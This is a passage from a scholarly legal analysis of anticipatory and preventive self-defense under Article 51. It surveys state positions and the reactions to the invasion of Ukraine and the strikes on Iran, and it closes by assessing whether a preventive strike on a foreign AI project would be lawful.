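The strictest view is that self-defense is lawful only after an armed attack has begun. In its January 2025 paper, the Permanent Mission of Mexico to the United Nations wrote that the Non-Aligned Movement, with 120 members, has consistently denied that anticipatory self-defense is ever lawful. If every member held that view, more than 60 percent of UN members would reject even a narrow right to strike first. But Mexico's source was an American casebook, not a statement by the Movement. In its summit declarations, the Movement calls Article 51 restrictive and opposes rewriting or reinterpreting it, but that does not settle whether the article permits force against an imminent attack. Mexico's footnote also lists the UN's 2004 High-level Panel as skeptical of anticipatory force, although the panel accepted force against an imminent attack.

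India, a founding member of the Movement, openly takes a different view. At the February 2021 meeting on Article 51, its deputy ambassador defended a "pre-emptive strike" on an armed group abroad when the group's attack is imminent (Naidu, 2021, *Upholding the collective security system of the UN Charter*). *India’s Decisive Turn on the Right of Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2021) points out that India did not say whether this right comes from Article 51 or from custom.

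China has come closer to stating the strict view itself. In a June 2005 position paper on UN reform, it accepted force without Security Council authorization only in self-defense under armed attack, and said the Council should decide whether an urgent threat exists. Brazil took a restrictive position at a 2018 meeting of the American Society of International Law. Just Security contrasts that position with the "broadly defined" imminence of the United States, Britain and Australia.

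The African Union's position on imminence is less clear. In the Ezulwini Consensus of March 2005, its common position on UN reform, it wanted to prohibit all force except self-defense under Article 51 and its own interventions against genocide and similar crimes. That excludes a separate right of preventive force, but it does not settle when the right under Article 51 begins.

France and Germany accept force against an imminent attack, as both explained in papers on cyberattacks. In 2019, the French armed forces ministry wrote that a state may, in exceptional circumstances, act before an attack that is imminent, certain and grave enough, but it rejected preventive self-defense. In March 2021, the German government also required an imminent attack and ruled out strikes on a prospective attacker who has not yet initiated an attack.

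I classified each state in the table by its own statements where possible. I put Israel under preventive force because of its arguments about Osirak and Iran, although it called the Iranian threat imminent.

| Position | State or group | Main statement | Do words and conduct differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after an attack begins | Non-Aligned Movement | Summit declarations on Article 51; Mexico's account, January 2025 | Members disagree; India accepts earlier force |
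| | China | Position paper on UN reform, June 2005 | Partly: condemned force against Iran in 2026 but abstained on Russia's invasion in 2022 |
| | Mexico | Position paper on Article 51, January 2025 | No clear conflict |
| | Brazil (probably) | Remarks at the American Society of International Law, 2018 | No clear conflict |
| | Iran (probably) | Security Council statement, February 28, 2026 | Yes: promised to spare its neighbors' interests, then struck them |
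| Imminent attack, strictly understood | France | Armed forces ministry paper, 2019 | No clear conflict |
| | Germany | Government paper, March 2021 | Partly: would not apply the law to its allies in 2026 |
| | India | Statement at the UN, February 2021 | Partly: bombed Balakot in 2019 without identifying a specific coming attack |
| Flexible imminence | United States | Egan's speech, April 2016 | Yes: attacked Iran in 2026 and then said it did not rely on imminence |
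| | United Kingdom | Wright's speech, January 2017 | Partly: killed Khan without knowing of a specific attack |
| | Australia | Brandis's speech, April 2017 | Partly: backed the 2026 attack on Iran |
| Preventive force | Israel | Council statement on Osirak, June 1981; letter on Iran, June 2025 | Yes: called a future nuclear danger "imminent" |
| Unclear | Russia | Article 51 letter, February 2022 | Yes: claimed to be forestalling a threat, but condemned the same reasoning about Iran |
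| | African Union | Ezulwini Consensus, March 2005 | No clear conflict |

Under the Bush doctrine, the United States would also have belonged under preventive force. Later administrations returned to the language of imminence.

### Russia's claim about Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, it sent the Security Council an Article 51 letter with a speech by President Vladimir Putin attached. *The 2022 Russian intervention in Ukraine* (Corten and Koutroulis, 2023) identifies Russia's main argument as the collective self-defense of Donetsk and Luhansk, two regions of eastern Ukraine that Russia had recognized as states three days earlier. But Putin also argued that Russia had to act first. He called a confrontation with hostile forces "inevitable" and "only a matter of time", and said they now wanted nuclear weapons.

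Corten and Koutroulis are not sure whether Putin was making a legal claim of preventive self-defense or only a political case for war. If it was a legal claim, it resembled the Bush doctrine, because Putin said an enemy would attack but not when.

Hardly any government accepted Russia's legal argument for invading Ukraine. On March 2, 2022, the General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore Russia's "aggression" as a violation of Article 2(4). Corten and Koutroulis examined statements by dozens of governments and found that only Syria endorsed the argument. North Korea and Eritrea voted with Russia, but they criticized Western policy instead of defending the invasion as legal. Bolivia abstained, but said it rejected any war of aggression and named Ukraine among the countries that had suffered one. Iran also abstained, arguing that only the Security Council may determine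 that a state has committed aggression.

Corten and Koutroulis conclude that states condemned the invasion broadly enough to reject every justification Russia offered or hinted at. That makes the vote strong evidence against preventive force, though less direct than it appears from the count. Most governments were reacting to an attempt to conquer a neighbor, and those that discussed Russia's reasoning in detail mostly addressed its recognition of Donetsk and Luhansk. The vote is also weak evidence of how states view flexible imminence, because a Ukrainian attack on Russia was not imminent under any definition.

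### Two attacks on Iran

The Israeli and American attacks on Iran in June 2025 divided governments much more. The 57 members of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation jointly called the attack a "flagrant violation" of the Charter, in a statement that Völkerrechtsblog quotes. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a bloc that includes China, Russia and Iran, condemned Israel's strikes. When the Security Council met on June 22, Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that the American strikes were lawful, and only Israel clearly supported them.

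Britain told the Council that Iran's nuclear program was a serious threat, that the United States had acted "to alleviate that threat", and that Britain had not taken part in the strikes. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) criticizes Britain for carefully avoiding any suggestion that the strikes were unlawful. Britain also did not call them lawful, although it has one of the most detailed public positions on imminence.

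The attack of February 28, 2026 won more open support, even though its legal basis was weaker. Prime Ministers Mark Carney of Canada and Anthony Albanese of Australia used almost the same words to support the United States "acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon". Ukraine, Albania and the head of NATO also backed the operation. Britain, France and Germany said jointly that they had not taken part, and condemned Iran's retaliation.

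Several European leaders played down the importance of international law. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that classifying the attack legally would have "relatively little effect" and that this was not the time to lecture allies. Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, said that international law "isn't the only framework". Maxime Prévot, the Belgian foreign minister, conceded that the operation "does not comply with the norms" but called it justified for global security.

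Spain was the first EU member to object strongly. Its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, rejected the "unilateral military action" and demanded full respect for international law. Italy later joined Spain in rejecting the legality of the attack, and Norway also said it was illegal. President Emmanuel Macron of France said the United States and Israel had acted outside international law, but held Iran mainly responsible for the war.

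The Security Council met on the day of the attack. The United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* summarizes the speeches:

- Russia said Iran had been "stabbed in the back" during negotiations and dismissed the claim that the aim was to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. Its foreign ministry called the attack "pre-planned and unprovoked", according to NPR's *Here's how world leaders are reacting to the US-Israel strikes on Iran* (2026).
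- China found it "shocking" that the strikes came in the middle of talks, and Pakistan condemned them as unwarranted.
- Colombia said that no state may claim a right to attack another to change its government.
- Somalia, speaking also for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia, warned that the whole region could descend into violence.
- Bahrain, speaking for the Gulf Cooperation Council, held Iran fully responsible for the strikes on its neighbors.

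Iran's ambassador rejected the claim of an imminent threat and said the attack met "none of the criteria of lawful self-defense". He based part of his argument on the facts, saying that Iran had been negotiating, so his speech does not show whether Iran would accept a first strike if there were better evidence of a threat. The African Union condemned both the American-Israeli attack and Iran's response.

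The Council later condemned Iran's strikes on the Gulf states in a resolution that cited Article 51. Russia and China abstained because the text ignored the attack on Iran, according to the Better World Campaign, an advocacy group. The resolution supports the Gulf states' right to defend themselves, but it is not evidence that the Council accepted the American and Israeli argument.

### Political support and legal acceptance

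A government's support for a strike helps form customary law only if the government believes the strike was lawful. The 2026 attack gained very little support of that kind. *War over law* (2026), from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, reports that no European leader argued that the war was legal. Carney and Albanese praised a preventive aim, but that is not the same as calling the attack self-defense.

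Some of the statements most favorable to the attack still support the existing rule. Prévot called the attack justified despite the law, so he must have thought the law forbade it. Merz asked what to do when international law "clearly reaches its limits", which implies that the law did not permit what he wanted to excuse.

Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, in Just Security, compare these reactions to those over Kosovo in 1999, when many governments regarded NATO's bombing as illegal but legitimate. They also suggest that some states may be reviving an older "right of self-preservation", under which a state could do whatever its survival required. They consider this highly problematic because any state could abuse such a right. *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply in Just Security, disputes that a failure to condemn the attack can support a new rule or exception. The reply is persuasive about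 the governments that explained themselves, since they cited political reality or Iran's crimes rather than a new legal right.

Legal scholars were much more outspoken. The Institute of International Law (2026), which rejected preventive self-defense in a resolution at Santiago in 2007, recalled that resolution in a declaration and said the attack challenged the prohibition of aggression. Its members' agreement is useful evidence of what the law is, but states make customary law, and many of them avoided the question.

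### Why a simple count misleads

Most claims of self-defense get no public answer. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum 2019), a Harvard Law School study, catalogues more than 400 communications to the Security Council between October 1945 and the end of 2018 in which states apparently reported acting in self-defense. Lewis and colleagues conclude that no amount of silence has clear legal force, that silence might count as acceptance only in particular circumstances, and that lawyers should not presume acceptance lightly. They also found that scholars who treat silence as legally significant usually do so to support a wider right to use force.

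Many governments may never see the letters, and the Security Council does not discuss all of them. By Mexico's count, it left ten undiscussed in 2020, seven in 2021, one in 2022 and four in 2023.

Even a government that knows about a claim may not know what it would be accepting. In *State silence in international law*, a talk to European government lawyers, Azaria (2026) argues that silence can signal acceptance only if the claim is clear and consistent. American officials gave three different justifications for the 2026 attack, citing decades of Iranian hostility, an expected Iranian retaliation and an existing war. A government that said nothing cannot have accepted all three. Azaria also surveyed government legal advisers and found that they disagree about whether a state that is not directly affected needs to react.

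In 2018 the 33 members of the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States voiced concern about the growing number of Article 51 letters and called for an open debate. Since 2022 Mexico has asked a General Assembly committee on the Charter to take up the subject, but the committee works by consensus, so a minority of states has been able to block the proposal. Mexico says that all the blocking states have invoked the unwilling or unable test. Because these states keep the question off the agenda, they cannot easily treat other states' silence as consent.

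Alliances also distort the count. President Trump threatened to sanction Spain over its legal position, and European governments wanted American help against Russia, so a muted statement from a European government may reflect fear of losing that help more than any view of Article 51.

Governments also tend to object when a rival uses force and to stay silent when a friend does. Russia condemned the attack on Iran four years after invading Ukraine. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia voted the same week for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia's violation of Article 2(4), but none of them condemned the attack on Iran that Saturday. Selective protests are still some evidence of the rule, because the protesting government has to state what the law forbids, but they are weak evidence that it would follow the rule itself.

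### Is any group large enough to make custom?

The flexible test has far too few supporters to show that the law has changed. Three close military allies have adopted Bethlehem's factors, and a state that accepts force against an "imminent" attack does not automatically accept their definition of the word. Azaria would look for clear and consistent claims by a broad and representative group of states, for example in a General Assembly debate, as evidence that a peremptory norm such as the ban on force had changed.

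A narrow right to act against an imminent attack has much broader support, from France, Germany and India as well as the three states that want a looser test. China and perhaps much of the Non-Aligned Movement still don't accept it. The strictest group may nominally be the largest, but that count relies on declarations that don't mention timing and includes members, such as India, that disagree with its position.

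The states in these groups agree most clearly that a state may not use force on its own against a danger that is not yet imminent. Israel and the United States have tested that limit, but both have usually described their targets as imminent threats or as enemies in an existing war.

Giving more weight to "specially affected" states, those with the most at stake in a rule, could lead to a different result. Kisla (2021), in *Two or more wrongs make a right*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Cape Town, argues that on this approach one can say custom has changed for self-defense against armed groups, though most scholars think it has not. Applied to imminence, the same approach would favor the United States, Britain and Israel only if "specially affected" meant the states that carry out strikes. Strikes have also affected Iraq, Syria, Pakistan and Iran, where they landed, and all four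 have protested.

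## Have powerful states changed the rule or only broken it?

Powerful states have changed what their own lawyers mean by "imminent", mainly for attacks by armed groups. They have not persuaded most other states to adopt that meaning, let alone to accept preventive self-defense. Some scholars argue instead that law follows power, so a claim that strong states repeat often enough becomes the rule. Others think the rule is intact and strong states have broken it. Since the attack on Iran in February 2026, a few lawyers have suggested that governments are starting to act outside the law altogether.

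### What would count as a change

Lawyers reach different answers partly because they use different methods. Corten (2020), in *Methodological Choices and Debates Concerning the Non-Use of Force*, contrasts an "extensive" approach with a "restrictive" one. Lawyers who take the extensive approach give custom priority over the Charter's text and look mainly at what states do. They think the law can change quickly, and some treat the United States and its allies as "custom pioneers" whose conduct counts for more. Lawyers who take the restrictive approach look mainly at what states say the law is, expect change to be slow, and give every state equal weight.

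Israel's 2007 strike on the Syrian reactor is a step toward a new rule under the first method, because hardly anyone protested, but it does not count toward one under the second, because Israel made no legal claim.

Corten firmly favors the restrictive method but doesn't think anyone can prove either method superior. Garwood-Gowers (2015), reviewing Corten's work, sets out the restrictive test in two steps: a state must clearly invoke a new right, or a new interpretation of an old one, in legal terms, and the international community as a whole must then accept it. The Bush administration came near the first step in 2002, when it proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat", but it then defended the Iraq war with Security Council resolutions. The United States, Britain and Australia took that step more plainly when they adopted Bethlehem's factors, but none of them has come close to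 winning the acceptance of the international community as a whole.

### Does the law follow power?

Michael Byers, a Canadian scholar of international law, explained in 2003 how a strong state might stretch the word "imminent". His paper *Letting the Exception Prove the Rule* starts with a June 2002 speech at West Point, in which President Bush promised to confront the worst threats "before they emerge". Byers thought a right that broad was unlikely to become customary law, because most countries could not use it and some might suffer from it. In his account, government lawyers therefore recast it that September as an adjustment to the familiar legal test of imminence.

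The new version sounded more reasonable but made the law vaguer, and Byers argued that vagueness helps powerful states. A government with large intelligence agencies can claim to have secret intelligence that an attack is near. It can also deny that a rival has met the same test. Britain's case against Reyaad Khan depended on intelligence of this kind, and even a parliamentary committee saw only part of it.

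Byers's precedent was Secretary of State George Shultz's 1986 claim that the United States could use force against states that harbored terrorists. Most states rejected the claim, and France and Spain closed their airspace to the American aircraft that bombed Libya that year. After September 11, 2001, other governments accepted much the same argument for the war in Afghanistan. Byers concluded that the "Shultz Doctrine" had become law after fifteen years, though only against states that sponsor terrorists who have already attacked.

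This is the best example of a strong state getting its way, but it has little to do with imminence, because the attack had already happened. The claim Bush made in 2002 has won less acceptance, and 24 years later hardly any government will defend preventive self-defense by name. In 2017, the British Attorney General adopted a flexible test of imminence but, in the same speech, denied any right to use force to stop threats from emerging.

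The political scientist Hurd (2019), in *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, thinks the change has gone much further. He argues that lawyers once asked whether an armed attack had occurred and now ask whether a state's vital security interests are at risk. He calls legal justification a "force multiplier" because a government that can plausibly claim self-defense suffers less political damage for going to war. This explains well why governments bother to stretch the imminence requirement. But Hurd infers the content of the law largely from what governments do and how they excuse it, which would mean that strong states can hardly ever break it.

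*International Law Won’t Save Us in the Iran War* (2026), an opinion piece in Fair Observer, extends this reasoning to the 2026 attack. It correctly points out that imminence no longer limits when a state may strike once lawyers assess what an enemy could do rather than what it is about to do. It then suggests that the attack may be legal under the law "as it is actually practiced". That conclusion does not follow, because disagreement about what the law permits does not make every attack lawful.

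Michael Glennon accused Bethlehem of preferring the views of the powerful to "the practice of all", though in *Law, Power, and Principles* he also refers to his earlier work on desuetude, the idea that a rule can lapse when states keep acting against it. After the invasion of Iraq he wrote, in a passage quoted by Corten, that there was "no international law governing use of force". These positions are compatible, since strong states might cause an old rule to lapse by breaking it without gaining the authority to make a new one. But if the old rule had lapsed, governments would have little reason to keep sending the Security Council letters explaining how they had complied with it.

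The doctrine of "specially affected" states would let powerful states shape customary law more directly. Kisla sees the risk of abuse and considers using peremptory norms and general principles of law to limit it. Since the ban on force is widely regarded as a peremptory norm, that limit could remove much of the influence the doctrine would give these states.

The reaction to the 2026 attack is the strongest evidence against the view that law follows power. The United States is the strongest military power in the world and was attacking an unpopular government, yet it could not get its allies to call the attack lawful. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, first supported the attack and later called it "inconsistent with international law", as Ken Watkin reports in Just Security. The State Department itself eventually said that it did not rely on imminence.

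### Has the rule survived being broken?

If the rule still holds, we would expect governments that strike early to deny that they are acting preventively and to present their strikes as responses to an attack. We would also expect other governments to object. Much of the record fits this pattern. The United States justified killing Soleimani by citing past attacks, and both it and Israel defended the 2026 attack as part of an existing war. These arguments may be weak, but a government that thought it had a right of preventive self-defense would not need them.

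Britain's conduct in 2026 is particularly good evidence because Britain has one of the loosest official tests of imminence. According to Watkin, it first cited international law when it refused to support the American attack. After an attack on its base in Cyprus, it let American forces use British bases for "specific and limited defensive action" against missile sites that Iran was using to strike countries in the region. Adil Haque doubts that Britain could separate this help from the wider American campaign. But Britain justified its help by pointing to missiles that Iran was already firing, although under its own test it could have relied on future attacks.

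Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton make the fullest case for the existing rule in Just Security. They accept that states often change customary law by breaking it, but argue that this works only when the states offer a new rule that everyone may use. The United States and Israel did not offer one. They did not seek the nine votes needed in the Security Council, and Dannenbaum and Hamilton think the two states would have fallen short even without a veto. They also did not try the General Assembly, which can recommend action when a veto blocks the Council. President Trump said that only his "own morality" limited his power. Dannenbaum and Hamilton conclude that the two governments wanted an exemption for themselves rather than a different law.

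This argument is persuasive about Iran, where the American explanations kept changing. It applies less well to the speeches of 2016 and 2017, in which government lawyers set out a general test of imminence that other states could in principle use.

Treating every excuse as support for the rule is also risky. If obeying a rule confirms it, and breaking it while claiming an exception confirms it too, almost nothing could show that it had changed. The most likely evidence of change is a gradual shift in what governments can call "imminent" without embarrassment. Dannenbaum and Hamilton concede part of this, writing that American administrations since at least 2003 have used expansive claims of self-defense in ways that weakened the rule.

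The mild reaction of many Western governments in 2026 is the strongest evidence against the view that the rule is intact. Theo Francken, Belgium's defense minister, called the attack "absolutely justified" and left its legality to lawyers. A rule loses much of its force when the governments that usually defend it treat breaches as a technicality, even if such remarks do not change the law.

### Has only the edge moved?

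A more modest account is that states have loosened the strict timing requirement for using force against armed groups but still reject preventive force against other states. This explains why Britain's killing of Khan drew little protest, while most states that took a legal position on Russia's invasion of Ukraine condemned it.

Officials have become more willing to accept that an attack by an armed group can give a state the right to use force in self-defense. Kisla describes asking senior German diplomats whether it could. They usually said that they now thought so, but would have denied it two or three years earlier. Watkin recalls that before September 11 many lawyers required proof that a state was responsible for the group's attack, and he quotes the scholar David Kretzmer's 2013 judgment that this was "no longer the majority view".

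But these changes concern *whom* a state may strike and do little to settle *when*. A government can accept that al-Qaeda is capable of an armed attack and still insist that the next one be close in time. The evidence of a change on timing is thinner, and consists mainly of the three governments' adoption of Bethlehem's factors and of silence after strikes on groups that few states wanted to defend.

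The same confusion affects claims about scholars. Van Steenberghe's *The Law of Self-Defence and the New Argumentative Landscape* (2016) found that scholarly orthodoxy had "dramatically switched" to a broad view of self-defense. In a sample of 61 articles published between 2001 and 2012, Jörg Kammerhofer, who favors a narrow view, counted 39 authors on the broad side, 13 on the narrow side and one too close to call. But he was comparing their views on how closely an armed attack must be linked to the country where the attackers are based, so the count does not show how many scholars accept a looser test of imminence.

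Corten also doubts that the sample is representative. It covered only work in English and German, and 38 of the authors were American. His own search of one legal database, using terms about self-defense and terrorism, returned 4,930 publications since 2000. He suspects that some of the apparent shift comes from authors citing one another until a new position looks normal. As a counterexample, he cites a 2016 plea against the abuse of self-defense, signed by 306 scholars from at least 36 countries, including Byers and Kammerhofer. Corten's own research center in Brussels started the plea, so it isn't a neutral sample either, but it does show that the narrow view still has many supporters.

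Van Steenberghe notes that scholars who favor a broad right of self-defense have come to pay less attention to state practice. Linderfalk, in *The Post-9/11 Discourse Revisited*, argues that many who wrote about the war in Afghanistan were reluctant to conclude that a country could suffer an attack like 9/11 and have no right to respond. He calls the resulting debate "poor science". The reluctance is understandable, but it makes scholars' change of view weaker evidence of what states had agreed to. Scholars did not shift in this way over Iran, and a broad consensus formed in 2026 that the attack on Iran was unlawful.

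Arguments for using force against armed groups have since been extended to states, which fits this account worst. Nicholas Tsagourias applied a flexible test of imminence to Iran in 2025, and Reed Rubinstein applied Egan's rule about ISIL to Iran in 2026. Few governments have accepted these extensions, so preventive force against states is still unlawful. But a looser test for terrorists gives lawyers ready-made arguments for striking a state, and the two governments that attacked Iran have shown that they will use them.

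### Acting outside the law

A government could also admit that its strike is unlawful and ask other states to excuse it. Byers proposed this in 2003 under the name "exceptional illegality". A state facing an exceptional danger would break the law without inventing a legal theory, and other states would judge its reasons afterward, using Webster's formula. A state that had "no moment for deliberation" might owe no compensation, while one that had time to go to the Security Council and did not would owe more.

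The proposal would help preserve the imminence requirement, because an openly unlawful strike doesn't change the meaning of "imminent". But somebody has to judge the strike and set the compensation, and no court has general jurisdiction over the United States or Israel. Without such a judge, exceptional illegality is no different from ordinary illegality.

In Just Security, Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany describe something similar in the reaction to the 2026 attack. Most lawyers thought it illegal, but many governments responded mildly or supported it. Fear of Washington explains part of the governments' response, but Cohen and Shany also think that Iran lost much of its standing when it massacred protesters in January 2026 and threatened its neighbors. Governments may therefore have treated the attack as "illegal but legitimate", like NATO's bombing over Kosovo.

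The comparison with Kosovo is weak. As Dannenbaum and Hamilton point out, supporters of NATO's campaign argued that it was tailored to stopping atrocities. Neither the United States nor Israel described the 2026 operation mainly in those terms, and neither sought international approval beforehand. Cohen and Shany themselves warn that an act one leader considers morally required may look immoral to another, which is why states need a common law.

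Cohen and Shany's other suggestion, a revived right of self-preservation, is more radical. Nineteenth-century governments used that right to justify preventive strikes and interventions in neighboring countries. Most lawyers think the UN Charter ended it, but Cohen and Shany see traces of it in the International Court of Justice's 1996 remark about a state's "very survival" and in Israel's fear of Iran. If the right revived, a state would have to show only that a danger threatened its existence, not that the danger was imminent.

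International law treats such emergencies inconsistently. Dill, a political scientist at Oxford, distinguishes emergencies in which law sets absolute limits on self-defense from those in which the sovereign decides what survival requires, and she finds elements of both in international law. So the idea of self-preservation is not absurd, but it poorly describes what happened in 2026. Israel and the United States both made ordinary self-defense arguments, as Cohen and Shany acknowledge, and the United States could hardly have claimed that Iran threatened its existence.

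As an example of the abuse that Cohen and Shany warn of, Iran could have invoked the same right in early 2026, after two stronger countries had bombed it. Dannenbaum and Hamilton doubt that even the governments supporting the attack would accept a standard that others could use against them. They add that countries under real threat, such as Ukraine and Taiwan, depend on other states' willingness to defend the existing limits on force.

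Watkin replied to both pairs of authors that reports of international law's death are "greatly exaggerated". He points out that even the Trump administration, which is openly dismissive of international law, still uses its vocabulary. But he does not defend the rule as it stands. He thinks narrow interpretations reflect the Cold War and that lawyers should stop examining each attack separately. In a long conflict like the one with Iran, he would ask whether the whole campaign is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate defensive goal. This test could restrain a government whose aims keep changing, and Watkin says the American case may be weakest on this point. But it would also let a state already in a conflict resume fighting after months of quiet without showing that another attack was imminent.

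## Would a preventive strike on a foreign AI project be lawful under any of these standards?

Bombing a foreign data center to stop a rival from building a powerful AI system would be preventive self-defense, which almost no state openly accepts. Of the standards governments and lawyers have relied on since 2002, only the Bush doctrine would support the strike. The main obstacle is that building an AI system, however powerful, is not evidence of a decision to attack.

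### Who proposes such force

In the best-known proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy*, two AI specialists and a former head of Google expect states to sabotage any rival that seeks sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across all strategically important fields (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They reason that a rival with such a system could dominate every other country or, if it lost control of the system, endanger them all. Either way, governments would fear for their survival and want to act while they still could. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and describe the sabotage as "preventive".

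Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later made the legal claim more directly in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, writing that pursuing AI dominance "can be considered an act of war". They were replying to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, who had called threats to sabotage a rival's AI project "unilateral and coercive". They argued that this description "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the bid for dominance is the coercive act and sabotage only preserves a balance of power.

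The UN Charter allows self-defense against an armed attack. An "act of war" or a threat to the balance of power is not enough. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted the rule. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticizes international law for leaving the development of disruptive weapons largely to contractors and commanders, and argues for regulating it. Until states accept such regulation, training a decisive AI system will not in itself be unlawful.

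Another group wants to use force to enforce a ban. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on advanced AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes this proposal. The If Anyone Builds It website, named after his 2025 book with Nate Soares, has a draft treaty that cites Article 51 and states that self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions" to prevent superintelligence. The treaty would allow "Protective Actions", including military strikes, against members and non-members, but only if they were necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and not a pretext for conquest or regime change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains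 a longer version with a commentary.

Nobody knows whether governments would carry out such a strike. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that sabotage or the threat of it will delay AI development by at least six months. Delaney considers missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects far outside current international norms, unlike cyberattacks, which are already common.

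### State A and State B

Suppose State B is three months from finishing an AI system that will give it a decisive military advantage over every other country. B has threatened no one. State A learns of the project from a reliable spy. A can destroy B's data center now, but once training ends, B will copy the system to sites A cannot find. The two countries are rivals but have never fought.

The strike fails the Caroline standard, even though A can say that its need to act is "instant" because its only chance will soon be gone. A has three months, which gives it time to deliberate and to demand inspections or go to the Security Council. It also cannot show that the danger is "overwhelming" when B has given no sign of wanting to attack.

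Under the Chatham House Principles, A can probably show that delay would leave it unable to defend itself. But it must also show an actual threat of attack, and although B will have the capability in three months, nothing suggests that it intends to attack.

A would have a stronger case under Bethlehem's factors, which set no minimum for how soon or how likely an attack must be. An attack with a decisive AI system could be enormous, and A expects no later opportunity to stop it. But A has no pattern of past attacks to cite and little basis for estimating how likely B is to attack. Bethlehem also wanted a high degree of confidence that an attack was imminent, and A can be confident only that B will soon have a powerful AI system. Because he wrote his principles for armed groups, A would have to explain why they apply to a state.

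The 2002 Bush doctrine, which lets the gravity of a threat outweigh uncertainty about the attack, suits A best. It still fits imperfectly, because the White House was writing about terrorists and rogue states, and B has no record of hostility. The reasoning also has no natural limit when the feared loss is total. A 0.1 percent chance that an AI system would kill all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, which a state could use to justify bombing almost any advanced AI laboratory, including an ally's.

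State A cannot rely on the accumulation of events, because State B has never attacked it. It also cannot claim an ongoing conflict, because a technological rivalry is not a war. A country that had recently exchanged fire with its target might be able to use either argument, but it would still have to explain how destroying an AI project would help end the attacks it was defending itself against.

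| Standard | A's best point | What A cannot show | Would it permit the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caroline standard | Its only chance to act is now | That it has no time to deliberate and no other means | No |
| Chatham House Principles | Delay may leave it defenseless | An actual threat of attack | No |
| Bethlehem's factors | The possible scale of an attack, and no later opportunity | A sound basis for expecting an attack | Almost certainly not |
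| 2002 Bush doctrine | The danger is grave enough to outweigh uncertainty | That other states accept the doctrine as law | Probably, but the doctrine is not law |
| Accumulation of events | None | Any earlier attack by B | No |
| Ongoing-conflict argument | None | An existing war in which A is defending itself | No |

The nearest precedents, Israel's strikes on Osirak in 1981 and on Iran in 2025, do little to support A's case. Most international lawyers considered them unlawful, even though Israel, unlike A, could point to earlier hostilities with the country it struck.

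### Time and intention

Progress in AI will weaken the objection that an attack is too far off. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections have superintelligence following within months to years once AI systems start designing their successors without human help. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks this stage might last only days or weeks. If a finished system could then plan and launch an attack within hours, a government that waited for visible preparations might see none in time. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, expects the concept of imminence to adapt to AI. Lawyers could reasonably adapt it by accepting evidence other than visible preparations that an attack is near.

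However fast AI develops, A still needs evidence that B intends to attack. When B finishes its system, its leaders may plan to use it for medicine, trade or their own defense, and may never have discussed a war. Waiting to strike until three hours before training ends, rather than three months, would not supply that evidence.

Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that America's rivals may be unsure whether AI can give one country a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage against them. If a government gave each of these a 50% chance, given the ones before it, it would put the chance that it faced such a threat at one in eight. State A's spy has settled the technical questions, but State A still has to guess what State B will do.

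The best reply is that B's intentions may change. Patell and Guest point out that a government can sincerely promise restraint and then abandon it once it has overwhelming power or new leaders. This is a good reason not to rely on B's promises, but B has not decided to break them, so a strike to forestall that decision would still be preventive.

As with a nuclear program, A would have a much better case if it had proof that the other state had decided to attack, such as an order to disable A's nuclear forces as soon as the system was ready.

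The example also makes A's case easier by giving the project a clear finishing date. Delaney argues that there is no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to justify sabotage, because a developer can add computing power gradually. A worried government could therefore call almost any stage of development its last chance to act.

### The best case for a strike

A's lawyers could argue that the imminence requirement assumes a country can survive long enough to defend itself. Countries usually could against armies, and often can against missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, and that a state with sole access to it could probably "completely dominate its rivals". If they are right, A permanently loses its ability to defend itself on the day B's system is finished, even if B doesn't attack that day. A right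 of self-defense that begins only when B decides to attack would then be worthless. A's lawyers could also cite the International Court of Justice, which treated a state's "very survival" as a special case in 1996.

This is a serious argument about necessity, but it doesn't supply the evidence A lacks. Even Michael Schmitt's last-window test requires an enemy committed to attacking, and the Court's remark about survival presupposes a right of self-defense that A does not yet have.

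A also might not be defenseless. Delaney thinks that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, because an attempt to disable an enemy's arsenal might leave dozens of warheads intact. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon has similar doubts. If A has no nuclear weapons, several countries can already destroy it, but that does not entitle it to bomb their missile factories.

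The argument would also give every other country the same right as A. All of them could lawfully bomb B, and if A took the lead in AI, they could lawfully bomb A. The UN's High-level Panel raised this objection to preventive force in 2004, and it is especially strong for AI because developers in more than one country want to build the same kind of system.

If a state strikes unlawfully, its target becomes the victim of an armed attack and may use force in self-defense. Between nuclear powers, that could lead to a worse disaster than the one the attacker feared. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", but they think either might take the risk if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

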